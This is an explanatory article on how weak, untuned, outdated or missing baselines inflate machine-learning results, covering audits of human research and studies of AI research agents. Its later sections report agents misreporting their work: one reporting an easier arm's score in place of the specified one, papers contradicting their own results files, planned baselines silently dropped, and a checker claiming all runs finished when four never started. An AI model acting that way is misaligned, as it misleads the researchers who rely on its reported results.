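# Weak, untuned and misconfigured baselines in experiments run by AI agents

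## What a baseline is for and how a weak one inflates a result

In machine learning, a baseline is the existing method or starting configuration that researchers compare a new method with. Most papers that propose a method rest on such a comparison. The new method scores higher on some test, and the researchers credit the difference to their idea. Language model agents now plan, code and run such experiments with little human help, and their baselines are often old, untuned, misconfigured or missing. Part of the difference in scores, sometimes all of it, then comes from how the agent set up the comparison and would disappear in a fair one.

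### What an experiment compares

Suppose a researcher is building a program to name the species of bird in a photograph. The researcher splits a collection of labelled photographs into training, validation and test data. The program learns from the training data. The researcher tries different versions of it on the validation data, keeps the best one, and only then scores it on the test data. The test data have to play no part in any choice because picking the best of fifty versions also tends to pick a lucky one, whose validation score is too high.

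Automated systems need the same separation. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that gives each task a search evaluation to rank candidate programs and, optionally, a separate final evaluation. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an agent hold back part of the training data for validation and kept the test labels outside the agent's sealed environment.

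A score of 90% on the test photographs is impressive if the collection holds two hundred species in equal numbers, but worthless if 90% of the photographs show pigeons, because a program that always answers "pigeon" would score the same. Ellington and colleagues call such a program a trivial predictor, meaning one that returns a constant or applies a fixed rule with nothing fitted to the data. They treat its score as the minimum for any real model. They argue that a new deep-learning method should also be compared with copies of itself that lack one component (ablations), with a simpler kind of model, and with the best existing models of similar complexity.

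The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a baseline as an experimental control. This is a stricter role than that of a competitor, because a control should differ from the new method only in the thing under study. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve the algorithms in existing code, applies this strictly. Its baseline is the repository's original code, run on the same hardware with the same time budget and evaluator, so a higher score has to come from the agent's change to the source code.

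Equal hardware is easier to arrange than equal tuning. Methods have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training rather than learned from data. The usual example is the learning rate, which sets how far the model's weights move at each update. A bad value can make a good method perform badly. Tuning means trying several configurations and keeping the one with the best validation score. The tuning budget is the number of configurations tried, or the compute spent trying them.

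Giving both methods the same learning rate is often unfair, because the best value for one may be a poor value for the other. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* separates scientific hyperparameters, whose effect the experimenter wants to measure, from nuisance hyperparameters, which need retuning for each setting of the scientific ones. Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, ask researchers to give every method the same configuration budget and to get the best achievable performance from each, including the competing methods.

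A baseline is also a particular piece of code that represents the existing method in the experiment. This reference implementation may be the original authors' release or someone else's rewrite. A results table usually gives only the method's name, so a reader can't tell whether the code was any good.

### Where the baseline enters an agent's run

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines an AI agent as a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. A research agent is one that does experiments. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it has to search the literature, form hypotheses, write training scripts with proper controls, run the code, analyse the logs, write the report, and retry when an experiment fails. The scaffold is the instructions, tools and control code around the model that make it work as an agent. *Improving Environment-Agnostic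 Agents* (2026) calls this a harness and includes memory mechanisms in it as well.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, built a deliberately minimal scaffold that saves a file at almost every step, so its runs are easy to follow. The agent receives a topic, such as computer vision, and searches the literature, newest papers first. It then writes its hypothesis and the related work into one file. The agent encounters rival methods at this stage but has not yet committed to any.

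The agent chooses its baselines in the next file, the experiment plan. Under the scaffold's guidelines, which are sensible, it should use at least two baselines, one simple and one strong or recent, and give them the same compute and tuning as the new method. It must not choose intentionally weak ones.

Then the agent writes code. Each baseline should get its own folder with a script and a configuration file. The agent picks or writes the reference implementation at this stage and sets the hyperparameters, with or without tuning. Running the script should leave logs and a results file in the same folder. Finally, the agent writes the paper and copies the numbers into a table.

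A baseline can go wrong at any of these points, and the finished table looks the same whichever it was. Good guidelines did not prevent it either. Zhang and colleagues found all three of their agents inclined to compare with older baselines, even when the related-work section named newer ones. (Their agents ran on Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and K2.5, since overtaken, and Gusev and Bernal Neira rightly insist that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date.)

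*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called The AI Scientist. In one mode, people give the system a template, which is working code that reproduces a training run of a popular algorithm. In its template-free mode, the agent works in four stages: it writes the starting code, tunes that code's hyperparameters, pursues its research idea and runs ablations. The tuning stage ends when the training curves converge and the code runs on at least two datasets. It doesn't require a reproduction check, which tests whether the baseline reaches its published score in the current setup. The agent can therefore build both sides of the comparison and move on with a baseline that performs well below what the method is known to achieve.

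*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system of the same name that has a partial safeguard against weak baselines. One agent first reproduces the existing method on a subset of the benchmark. No critic reviews that reproduction and no refinement step improves it, whereas each new idea can go through repeated rounds of engineering, including hyperparameter tuning. If an idea survives comparison with the reproduction, the system runs it on the full benchmark and compares it with the originally published result. A poor reproduction can therefore let a weak idea through the first comparison but should not help it through the second.

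### The arithmetic

Write N for the new method's score, R for the baseline's score as the experiment ran it, and P for the score the baseline reaches when someone chooses, tunes and configures it properly. Higher is better. The reported gain is N − R. Adding and subtracting P gives

N − R = (N − P) + (P − R)

or, in words,

reported gain = real gain + baseline shortfall.

Suppose a baseline scores 80.0 when properly set up but only 76.0 as run, and the new method scores 79.5. The reported gain is 79.5 − 76.0 = +3.5, but the real gain is 79.5 − 80.0 = −0.5. The baseline's 4.0-point shortfall makes a slightly worse method look like an improvement. This can happen even if nobody falsified anything and every number in the table is an accurate record of a run.

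If a baseline's score is too low by more than the reported gain, the new method is actually worse than a properly run baseline. Small gains are therefore the most fragile. For example, a reported improvement of 0.5 points is really a loss of 0.1 points if the baseline is 0.6 points too low.

The identity also applies when the comparison omits a competing method. With several baselines, R is the best score among those in the table, and P is the best score that any relevant existing method would reach if properly run. If an agent runs its only baseline properly and gets 76.0, but leaves out a newer method that scores 80.0, the shortfall is again 4.0.

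For error rates and losses, where lower is better, the signs reverse. For speed, the identity becomes a product. If training takes 100 hours with the new method, 140 with the baseline as run and 110 with the baseline properly tuned, the reported speedup of 1.4 is the real speedup of 1.1 times about 1.27, the factor by which poor tuning slowed the baseline.

Those figures are invented, but something similar has happened with optimizers, the rules that update a model's weights during training. AdamW is the default that new optimizers try to beat. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) tested claims of 1.4 to 2 times faster training by rerunning the comparison with every optimizer carefully tuned. The fastest group trained 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models of 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The paper attributes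 the discrepancy to both unequal tuning and limited or misleading evaluation, so weak baselines explain some of the lost speedup but not necessarily all of it. In *Navigating LLM Valley*, Ranganath (2026) adds that optimizer papers differ in so many other ways, such as model scale, dataset, batch size and hardware, that readers often can't tell which difference a gain reflects.

Nobody knows exactly how well an existing method could score under the same conditions as a new one. The best available estimate is the highest score it has reached under those conditions, but more tuning might raise it further, so the measured shortfall of a weak baseline is usually an underestimate. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used the best value recorded in other papers. He found that 67.1% of the papers he analysed, from a field that predates research agents, included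 a result for which a significantly better value of the same method was already available.

Agents' gains can't generally be attributed to poorly tuned baselines. A tuning-only control, in which only the hyperparameters may change, helps show how much of a gain tuning alone can produce. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave an agent the same model, hardware and twelve hours as in the main experiment but let it do only tuning. This recovered roughly half of the original gain on two benchmarks and a small part elsewhere. On CheMixHub, a benchmark about chemical mixtures, tuning gained 1.4, compared with 11.9 for the unrestricted agent. Ten of the twenty baselines had already been tuned in their source papers, which probably helps explain why further tuning gained so little.

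A baseline's score alone doesn't show whether the baseline is weak. In *RSI-Forge* (2026), agents beat the reproduced baseline in 68 of 120 research environments. The median normalised baseline score was 0.46 in those environments and 0.76 in the ones where no agent beat the baseline. Weak reproductions would produce this pattern, but so would hard problems on which the existing method, properly run, still leaves a lot of room for improvement.

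### Faults that create a shortfall and faults that don't

Four kinds of mistake make R too low:

- The agent compares its method with an outdated rival, or leaves the relevant one out, and in the worst case prints a score for a baseline it never ran.
- It tunes the new method over many runs and leaves the baseline at its default settings, which can produce a gain even between two identical methods, because the best of many tries tends to beat a single try.
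- It configures the reference implementation wrongly, for instance with the wrong preprocessing or with settings meant for another dataset.
- It omits a simple method, such as a linear model, that would do the job as well as the elaborate ones in the table.

Random variation between runs and leaked test data also distort comparisons, but they need different remedies from a weak baseline. On a training task in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), rerunning the same configuration changed the loss by more than most changes of configuration did. Averaging over more runs shrinks this error but does not reduce a weak baseline's shortfall. Leaked test data inflate a score because the method, or whoever selects it, has had access to the answers. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) lists leakage as one pitfall of AI scientist systems, and running many variants and reporting the one with the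 best test result as another.

A bug in the new method usually has the opposite effect and hides a gain. In the example above, suppose a coding error cost the new method 1.5 points. With the error fixed, the method would score 81.0, one point better than the proper baseline. The reported +3.5 would still be wrong, but the idea would be useful.

### Two levels of comparison

So far, the agent has been comparing its method with a baseline inside its own experiment. The same identity holds when people evaluate the agent system itself. The new method is then the whole agent, and the baseline is a simpler way of doing the same job, such as a plainer scaffold or an ordinary hyperparameter search.

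*FML-bench* (2026) shows why a comparison should include a simple agent as a baseline. Over 18 research tasks, the best agent, which explores a branching tree of experiments, had a mean normalised improvement of 0.193. Autoresearch, a simple greedy agent, reached 0.192. If the best agent had been compared only with the middle- and bottom-ranked agents, tree search would have looked like a clear advance.

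A baseline agent can also be weak because it lacks a simple instruction. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines agent evolution, in which an automatic procedure repeatedly modifies an agent and keeps the changes that seem to help. Across 27 model-benchmark pairs with reported gains above 3 percentage points, adding a one-sentence instruction to the unevolved agent recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence told the agent to do something that the evaluation rewarded on most tasks. When these shortcuts were repaired, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

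*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) sets a better standard. It compares automatically rewritten research agents with a strong human-developed agent, holds the evaluation budget fixed so that gains from extra compute aren't mistaken for a better algorithm, and includes tasks that weren't used to select the winners.

The levels are easy to confuse because results from one are used in the other. Nam and colleagues compare ScientistTwo with AutoSOTA, an agent system that optimises existing code, partly by their median gains over human methods, which are 7.7% and 2.7% respectively. Each reported gain comes from an experiment with its own baseline, so a system with weaker baselines would rank higher on this measure without doing better research.

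## Weak baselines in human machine-learning research

Researchers published gains over weak baselines long before language models ran experiments. Much of the evidence comes from audits that repeat published comparisons more carefully. In most audits, the auditors hold the task, data and scoring constant, give old and new methods equal effort, and count how many of the claimed advances remain. In effect, they replace the baseline's score as run (R) with a better estimate of its proper score (P).

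### Ten years of gains in search

*Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009) was an influential early audit of search-engine research. It covered the papers of two information-retrieval conferences, going back to 1998 for one and 2004 for the other. It tabulated the baseline's score and the new method's score in 108 papers that used collections from TREC. TREC is a yearly evaluation in which research groups run their search systems on shared documents and queries.

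If the gains had been real and had built on one another, scores on any given collection should have risen over the decade. On the standard document-search collections they didn't. The baselines of 2008 were no better than those of 1998, so each new paper improved on roughly the same starting point. Only three papers beat the best automatic system from the original TREC evaluation. Terrier, a search system that anyone could download, outscored all but four of the results published on one collection since its release in 2005. (A different task, finding the key web pages on a topic, did show steady gains, so the tabulation could detect progress where there was some.)

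The full version of the survey, *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009), notes that many of these papers claimed statistically significant gains, but that their chosen baselines were often worse than the median system in the original TREC evaluation.

The survey compared published numbers without re-running any of the systems, and Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* that its best-known graphs mix queries of different lengths. The top TREC systems usually had a long description of what the user wanted, while many later papers used only a short title. Among title-only results, each collection had some papers that beat the best TREC score, and on two collections most did. Search had improved more than readers of the survey tended to conclude, although many baselines were still weak.

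Kharazmi and colleagues also asked whether a gain over a weak baseline predicts a gain over a strong one. They re-ranked 71 sets of search results that research groups had submitted to TREC, using techniques meant to cover more of a query's possible meanings. One technique, supplied with TREC's own list of those meanings, significantly improved 94.7% of the weak systems, 59.5% of the middling ones and 10% of the strong ones. Other techniques made many of the strong systems significantly worse. The strong systems could still have been improved, since an ideal re-ranking of the same documents scored much higher.

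When the new method is an addition to an existing system, using a better system changes the new method's score (N) as well as the baseline's (R). Subtracting the baseline's shortfall from the reported gain then gives the wrong answer, so researchers have to add the technique to the strong system and measure again. Few in this area did. Kharazmi and colleagues examined seven papers on such techniques published after the 2009 survey, and none used a baseline from the strong group.

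### Equal tuning

Published scores don't show what an old method would have achieved with better settings. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tested this for the language models of the time, small networks that predict the next word or character of a text. It compared the usual baseline, a 1997 network design called the LSTM, with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design that an automated search had produced. An automatic tuner chose the settings for all three, and the networks in each comparison had the same number of parameters.

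The models were compared on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, the published perplexity was 65.4 for the highway network and 69.0 for the best earlier LSTM of similar size. Careful tuning reversed the order, with the LSTM reaching 58.3 and the highway network 62.2. The highway network improved less, and Melis and colleagues thought this was most likely because its inventors had already tuned it heavily, though they couldn't rule out that their own setup favoured LSTMs.

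The result for NAS is less clear. NAS scored 59.7, but the auditors tried it at only one depth and the LSTM at three. With a single layer, the LSTM scored 59.5, and Melis and colleagues consider a gap of 1.0 necessary to separate two models reliably on this data. On a second collection, the single-layer LSTM won by 3.9 points. On a third, the LSTM and the highway network were almost level. The audit overturns the published ranking but doesn't establish that the LSTM is the better design everywhere.

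Image generators had a similar problem. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven versions of the GAN. They gave nearly all of them the same architecture and tried 100 random configurations of each on four image datasets, then retrained the best configuration 50 times from different random starting points. They found no evidence that any version consistently outperformed the non-saturating GAN from the original GAN paper.

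The word "consistently" matters in that sentence, because some of the newer ideas probably did help on some data. The score measured the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. On photographs of faces, one newer version scored 30.0 and the non-saturating GAN scored 55.0, but on handwritten digits the same newer version scored 20.3 and the non-saturating GAN scored 6.8. Another newer version, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, though the margin ranged from clear to almost nothing (6.7 against 6.8 on the digits).

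Lucic and colleagues' stronger finding was that a supposedly bad method with a large tuning budget could beat a good one with a small budget. They resampled their runs to estimate the best score each method would reach after a given number of tries. They recommended reporting how the best score changes with the budget, because readers can't tell from each method's best score alone whether an algorithm is better or was just tuned for longer.

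### Copied scores

In metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, many researchers copied baseline scores instead of rerunning the baselines, which would have limited the damage from a bad run. The baselines included the contrastive and triplet losses, two classic methods from 2006 named after the quantity that training tries to reduce, called a loss. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss and to improve on the triplet loss by nearly half.

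Some of the low baseline scores appear to come from a single 2016 paper, whose results later authors kept citing. Its code drew only N/2 pairs of images from a batch of N, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs for a batch of 32. It also set the triplet loss's main hyperparameter, the margin, to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1.

Some papers also changed other parts of the experiment along with the method. One widely cited 2017 paper used the ResNet50 network and compared its results with those of methods built on the older GoogleNet. On a dataset of car photographs, ResNet50 scores 43.5 and GoogleNet 33.9 before any training for the task. A reader would have credited the new method with an advantage that came from the network.

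Musgrave and colleagues re-ran thirteen losses, plus one combined with a rule for picking training examples. They used the same network for all of them and gave each 50 rounds of automatic tuning without using the test data. The trend from 2006 to 2019 was nearly flat. The contrastive loss did best on photographs of birds, where 68.1% of test images had a nearest neighbour showing the same species. On cars, its equivalent score was 81.8% and the best newer method's was 85.5%, a real improvement but far from a doubling.

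Recommender systems provide an even clearer example. MovieLens 10M is a collection of ten million film ratings, and for about five years researchers reported steady progress at predicting them. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) retested matrix factorisation, an older method that represents each user and each film as a list of numbers and combines the two lists to predict a rating. Earlier papers had reported an error of 0.8197 for a version trained by Bayesian sampling. Rendle and colleagues got 0.7633 from the same method, slightly lower than the best published error for a new method, 0.7634.

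Lower is better here, so the reported gain over the old figure is 0.8197 − 0.7634 = 0.0563. The baseline's shortfall is 0.8197 − 0.7633 = 0.0564, which leaves a real gain of −0.0001. This is a tie, so five years of apparent progress over the baseline disappear. Adding features known for a decade lowered the error to 0.7485. That model also used which films each user had rated in the test data, though not the ratings themselves, and its results were slightly worse without that information.

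Two of the published baselines, with results of 0.8256 and 0.803, were essentially the same method under different names, so the gap between them could only come from how people had set it up. That gap was a warning sign. Error bars did not reveal the problem, because repeated runs of a poor setup agree closely. One paper reported a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for its badly performing baseline. Sharing code did not help either, since rerunning it reproduces the poor setup along with the result.

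### Missing rivals and unequal terms

Many recommender papers also left out simple methods that would have outperformed the ones they proposed. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers from four conferences between 2015 and 2018, each proposing a neural network that recommends a short list of items. They asked the authors for missing code and data, waited 30 days, and were able to reproduce 7 of the 18.

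They then added simple methods to each comparison. One recommends the most popular items to everybody, others look for similar users or items, and two follow random paths through the network of users and purchases. They tried 35 configurations of each method that could be tuned. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to at least one of the simple methods. On one dataset of product reviews, the neural method put the right item in its top five 42% of the time, while the list of popular items, which the original paper hadn't included, did so 54% of the time.

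In an extended version, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 reproducible methods.

At least one reversal came from the data split rather than a weak baseline. A neural method beat all the simple ones by a wide margin on the data its authors had shared, but Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that the split between training and test data didn't look random. With a new random split, the method did slightly worse than recommending the most popular items. An audit that only re-tuned the baselines on the original split would have missed the problem with the split.

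The audit with the broadest count comes from physics. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as the speed and pressure of a fluid change over space and time. Solving them on a computer is slow, so many researchers have trained neural networks to do it faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every paper up to April 2023 that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard solver on a fluid-related equation. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster.

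They judged each claim by two rules. First, the comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time. An ordinary solver runs much faster on a coarser grid but is less accurate, so comparing a rough neural solution with a very precise standard one exaggerates the neural solver's speed advantage. Second, the standard solver must be efficient for that equation.

Of the 76 winning claims, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 passed. The claims that passed tended to be smaller, so a large speedup in this field was a reason to suspect the baseline. The ratings involve expert judgement, particularly about which solver counts as efficient, and McGreivy and Hakim gave papers the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure.

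The study tested results from ten papers against a stronger baseline, and seven of the ten reversed. A claimed 80-fold speedup became a slight slowdown, and a claimed 12-fold speedup became a 35- to 500-fold slowdown. Among the three results that did not reverse, two speedups of about 1,000-fold shrank to sevenfold. The ten were mostly well-cited papers on simple problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate of how many claims across the field would reverse.

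### Why people neglect baselines

The usual explanation for weak baselines starts with publication incentives. According to Rendle and colleagues, reviewers reward novelty, and a better result from an old method is hard to publish. McGreivy and Hakim add that positive results are more likely to be accepted at prestigious venues and later cited. Careers in the field also depend on the idea that machine learning is useful for science, which is another reason negative results are unwelcome.

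Rendle and colleagues support their account by comparing two benchmarks, the Netflix Prize and MovieLens, in something close to a natural experiment. The Netflix Prize, a contest that ended in 2009, rewarded accurate predictions of film ratings regardless of method, so contestants had good reason to improve simple methods. Between a 2007 workshop and the later results, the error of plain matrix factorisation fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985. This gain came entirely from running a known method better, and it was slightly larger than the improvement in the competition's leading score from 2007 to 2008. MovieLens offered no such reward, and its baselines stayed poor for years. The contrast fits the incentive explanation, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

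Selective reporting makes the literature look even better. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 papers that reported beating a standard method with a random sample of 60 that used a type of neural solver widely known to be slower than standard methods. In the first group, 80% of abstracts mentioned relative speed or compute use, compared with 8% in the second. This is evidence that authors leave out unflattering comparisons. It doesn't show that they choose weak baselines on purpose, and McGreivy and Hakim attribute much of the problem to well-meaning researchers making many small choices after seeing their results.

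Researchers can put less effort into a baseline than into their own method without any bad motive. Someone inventing a method will run it hundreds of times while getting it to work, and will learn something about its settings from each run. Melis and colleagues call this extra tuning nearly unavoidable. The inventor then runs the baseline a few times, often without having used it before.

Lack of expertise makes the difference larger. Rendle and colleagues suspect that even a proper hyperparameter search can fail, because it covers the wrong range or leaves out choices that an experienced user makes without thinking, such as shuffling the training data or stopping early. McGreivy and Hakim point out that choosing a solver for a fluid equation can be hard even for people who have spent years designing solvers, and most machine-learning researchers don't have that experience.

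Once a weak baseline is published, later papers reuse it, either by copying its score or by adopting the method as their own baseline. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that several recent papers had used a 2017 neural recommender as a state-of-the-art baseline, although simple methods beat it on one dataset and a linear model from 2011 beat it on the other. A paper that compared a new neural network only with that recommender could report an advance even if the network was worse than the linear model. The problem is harder to notice when papers test on different data. Armstrong and colleagues counted 83 different test collections in the 108 papers they studied, so readers could compare few of the results directly.

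### Costs and survivors

Doing all this properly takes so much computation that a research group can't do it for every baseline in every paper. Lucic and colleagues estimated that reproducing their study would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor. Melis and colleagues needed thousands of training runs even after cutting their list of hyperparameters to six or seven, and they warned that machine translation, with its larger datasets, would require much more computation.

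The auditors disagree about the remedy. Musgrave and colleagues blame authors for citing old numbers instead of implementing the baselines themselves. Rendle and colleagues think authors should run fewer baselines, because they will mostly run them badly, and should compare with well-established scores on shared benchmarks. Both positions have evidence behind them, but MovieLens 10M was already a shared benchmark, and its established scores were wrong. Rendle and colleagues accept that copying scores from a common table is safe only if somebody has a reason to keep improving the old entries.

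Some of the reported improvements were real. In the first recommender audit, a neural method called Mult-VAE beat all the simple baselines by 10% to 20%, though its advantage over a well-tuned linear model was much smaller and depended on the measure. The better metric-learning losses kept a lead of a few points on the cars dataset, and some neural solvers are several times faster. Reading these audits as proof that nothing improved would repeat the mistake that readers of the 2009 search survey made.

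Audits can also be unfair to the new methods, because an auditor who sets out to defend a baseline may be tempted to favor it, much as an author may be tempted to favor a new method. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues re-tuned the simple baselines but kept the neural methods at the settings reported as best in the original papers. This is defensible because the datasets were the same, but the tuning effort wasn't equal. Musgrave and colleagues used batches of 32 images in their main comparison, and one loss function did poorly until they tried batches of 256, when it caught up with the rest. Rendle and colleagues concede that the newer rating methods might also improve with more tuning.

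Weak baselines have persisted despite warnings. Wen and colleagues' 2025 optimizer comparison and Ritzert's 2026 analysis of graph machine learning both found baselines whose performance was understated, though neither estimates how common the problem is across machine learning.

### What agents could inherit

Language models learn from text that includes research papers, and research agents often start with code that people have published. An agent that reuses a repository with a bad baseline setting, or copies a wrong score from a results table, will repeat the error unless something makes it check. None of these audits measured how often this happens, since they all examined work by people.

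A second possibility, which is a conjecture, is that a model trained on thousands of papers with old or lightly tuned baselines might come to treat such comparisons as normal. Zhang and colleagues saw their agents prefer older baselines, which fits this idea, but older methods also have more code available and appear more often in the literature. An agent could prefer them for those reasons without having learned bad scientific practice.

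To separate the explanations, researchers could give agents the same task and available code but different background papers, some with carefully tuned baselines and some with neglected ones. If the agents tuned their own baselines more after reading the careful papers, that would show they take their standards from what they read. It wouldn't show whether training had taught them to neglect baselines, because testing that would require training otherwise identical models on different literature.

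## Outdated, missing and never-run comparisons in agent-written papers

Much of what is known about the baselines research agents choose comes from one study. Zhang and colleagues used their minimal scaffold, ResearchArena, to produce 117 papers with three agents: Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code running K2.5. Each agent wrote 39 papers, three on each of 13 computer-science topics. Eight topics, such as computer vision and generative models, need a GPU, and the other five, such as compiler optimisation and data cleaning, run on CPUs.

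Kimi Code proposed a new method in 79% of its papers, Claude Code in 46% and Codex in 13%. Most of Codex's papers were small empirical studies. Papers that propose a method depend most heavily on their baselines, so the agents weren't equally exposed to baseline problems.

### Three reviews of every paper

The automated Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored each manuscript from 0 to 10 without seeing any code. The three agents then each reviewed all 117 papers with read-only access to the code, logs and results, for 351 reviews in total. Finally, two of the human researchers inspected each paper along with its files and automated reviews.

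Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 in reviews of the manuscript alone, compared with 4.93 for Codex and 4.24 for Kimi Code. The same reviewer gave an average of 5.59 to papers accepted in 2025 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and 5.34 to papers the conference rejected. Scores from reviews with access to the files were lower by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

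That drop can't all be attributed to the files, because the reviewers changed too. Codex gave the 117 papers an average score of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave the same papers 5.69, a difference more than three times as large as any of the drops. A better-controlled test would have the same reviewer score every paper with and without the files.

The manuscript-only scores are also a poor guide to quality. Human reviewers had scored the accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones, but the automated reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. The human inspection is better evidence because it rests on checkable facts, such as whether a number in a table matches the results file. Codex's papers conflicted with their own files in 5% of cases, Claude Code's in 31% and Kimi Code's in 77%.

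### Older rivals

The literature search doesn't fully explain why all three agents tended to choose older baselines. When a related-work section named newer methods, the search had found them, but they were dropped between the proposal and the experiment plan.

The guidelines may have allowed outdated baselines. They required two baselines, and the stricter requirement was that one be "strong/recent", so an old method with a good reputation would qualify. The checklist at the end of the planning guidelines required only two meaningful baselines and set no limit on their age.

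A reader can spot an outdated baseline from the paper alone, by comparing the methods named under related work with the rows of the results table. But the reader can't tell whether leaving out a newer method matters. That method may address a slightly different task, take too much compute to run, or be no better than the old one, as the contrastive loss's successors turned out to be on photographs of birds. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the omitted methods to find out whether the omissions mattered.

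They don't give a rate for outdated baselines either. Their human inspection deliberately focused on integrity, and the reviewing agents' instructions covered whether a paper had at least two meaningful baselines and a fair comparison, but not whether the baselines were current. The finding carries some weight because it comes from people who had read all 117 papers, but it can't be converted into a percentage.

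*RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, describes an agent that was told to measure one arm of an experiment but switched to another because it was easier to implement. Neither arm had published code, so the agent would have had to write either one itself. It switched before writing any code, never measured the specified arm, and reported the other arm's score instead.

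The switch was easy to spot because the task specified the correct baseline in advance. Open-ended research has no specified baseline, so the same decision would look like an ordinary choice of comparison. The reason for it might appear in the agent's log but probably not in the paper.

### The closest rival left out

One of Claude Code's papers studies how the operations in a data-cleaning pipeline affect one another. It closely resembles existing work called ShapleyPipe but neither cites nor tests it. Zhang and colleagues point out that without this comparison, the paper can't establish that its approach is new or better. They say the agents' papers commonly omit the most relevant earlier work, but again give no count.

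The paper scored 5.60 from the manuscript-only reviewer and 5.33 from the agents that could see its files, both above Claude Code's respective averages of 5.45 and about 4.60. Checking the paper against its files couldn't expose the omission of ShapleyPipe, because it was absent from the references, the code and the results. Only a search of the outside literature could reveal it. The reviewing agents' instructions required at least five such searches, but their score suggests that they either missed ShapleyPipe or didn't penalise the omission much.

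Outdated and missing comparisons start at the literature search, before the agent has planned anything, and a thin search makes them more likely. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave an agent built on Opus 4.8 the same starting points as two human teams. One of the agent's papers had 36 references, against 69 in the corresponding human paper, and the other had 16 against 52. Experts rejected both of the agent's papers. A short reference list doesn't prove that a particular baseline is missing, but it gives the agent fewer candidates to choose from.

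The same agent received AI reviews during its work. When these were negative, it mostly added caveats to its findings and continued in the same direction. If a reviewer points out a missing baseline, an agent may therefore list it as a limitation instead of running it.

### Planned baselines that disappear

Sometimes the agent finds a suitable baseline, plans to test it and then never does. Zhang and colleagues classify this as plan/execution mismatch, a category that covers any executed work that departs from the plan or the manuscript. They found such mismatches in 7 of Claude Code's 39 papers (17.9%), 8 of Codex's 39 (20.5%) and 13 of Kimi Code's 39 (33.3%).

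These figures don't measure how often baselines are missing. The category also counts other omissions, such as an ablation that the agent planned but never ran, which inflates the figures, and it leaves out every rival that the agent never planned to test, including ShapleyPipe, which lowers them.

Zhang and colleagues blame over-ambitious planning for Kimi Code's high rate. It planned 13.2 experiments per paper, the most of the three agents, but spent only 4.1 hours on the whole process. Ambitious planning can't be the full explanation, though, because Claude Code planned 10.6 experiments per paper, nearly twice Codex's 5.7, and had slightly fewer mismatches than Codex. Claude Code also spent 13.0 hours on each paper, against Codex's 6.8, so it may have worked long enough to finish what it planned.

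To test whether a lack of computing power was holding the agents back, Zhang and colleagues had Codex repeat the eight graphics-processor topics on faster H100 hardware, with three papers per topic and a matched budget. The average score from the reviews with file access fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The researchers concluded that the bottleneck was the agent's experimental design, not its hardware.

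This is indirect evidence about baselines, because the review score also reflects qualities such as novelty and clarity, and there is no new mismatch rate for the rerun. Codex also had the least to gain. It planned the fewest experiments, and only 3 of its 24 papers on those topics (12.5%) had a mismatch before the rerun. Repeating the test with Kimi Code would have been more informative, since a third of its papers departed from their plans. However, faster hardware might not have helped an agent that stopped after four hours.

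A dropped baseline is easy to spot in the files, because the plan lists a method that has no code or results. Under the scaffold's guidelines, agents were also supposed to leave a note explaining any step they skipped. But readers of the paper don't usually see the plan, and a results table with one fewer row doesn't look odd.

An agent can also leave out planned experiments without noticing. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave agents published science papers and asked them to carry out follow-up studies that the original scientists had proposed. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes each, but its launch script included them at only one size. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, using the script's list of runs instead of the original plan. The program therefore reported 41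 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

A baseline could vanish the same way those four runs did, though none of them was a baseline. The agent would then write its paper believing, from its records, that it had completed the comparison.

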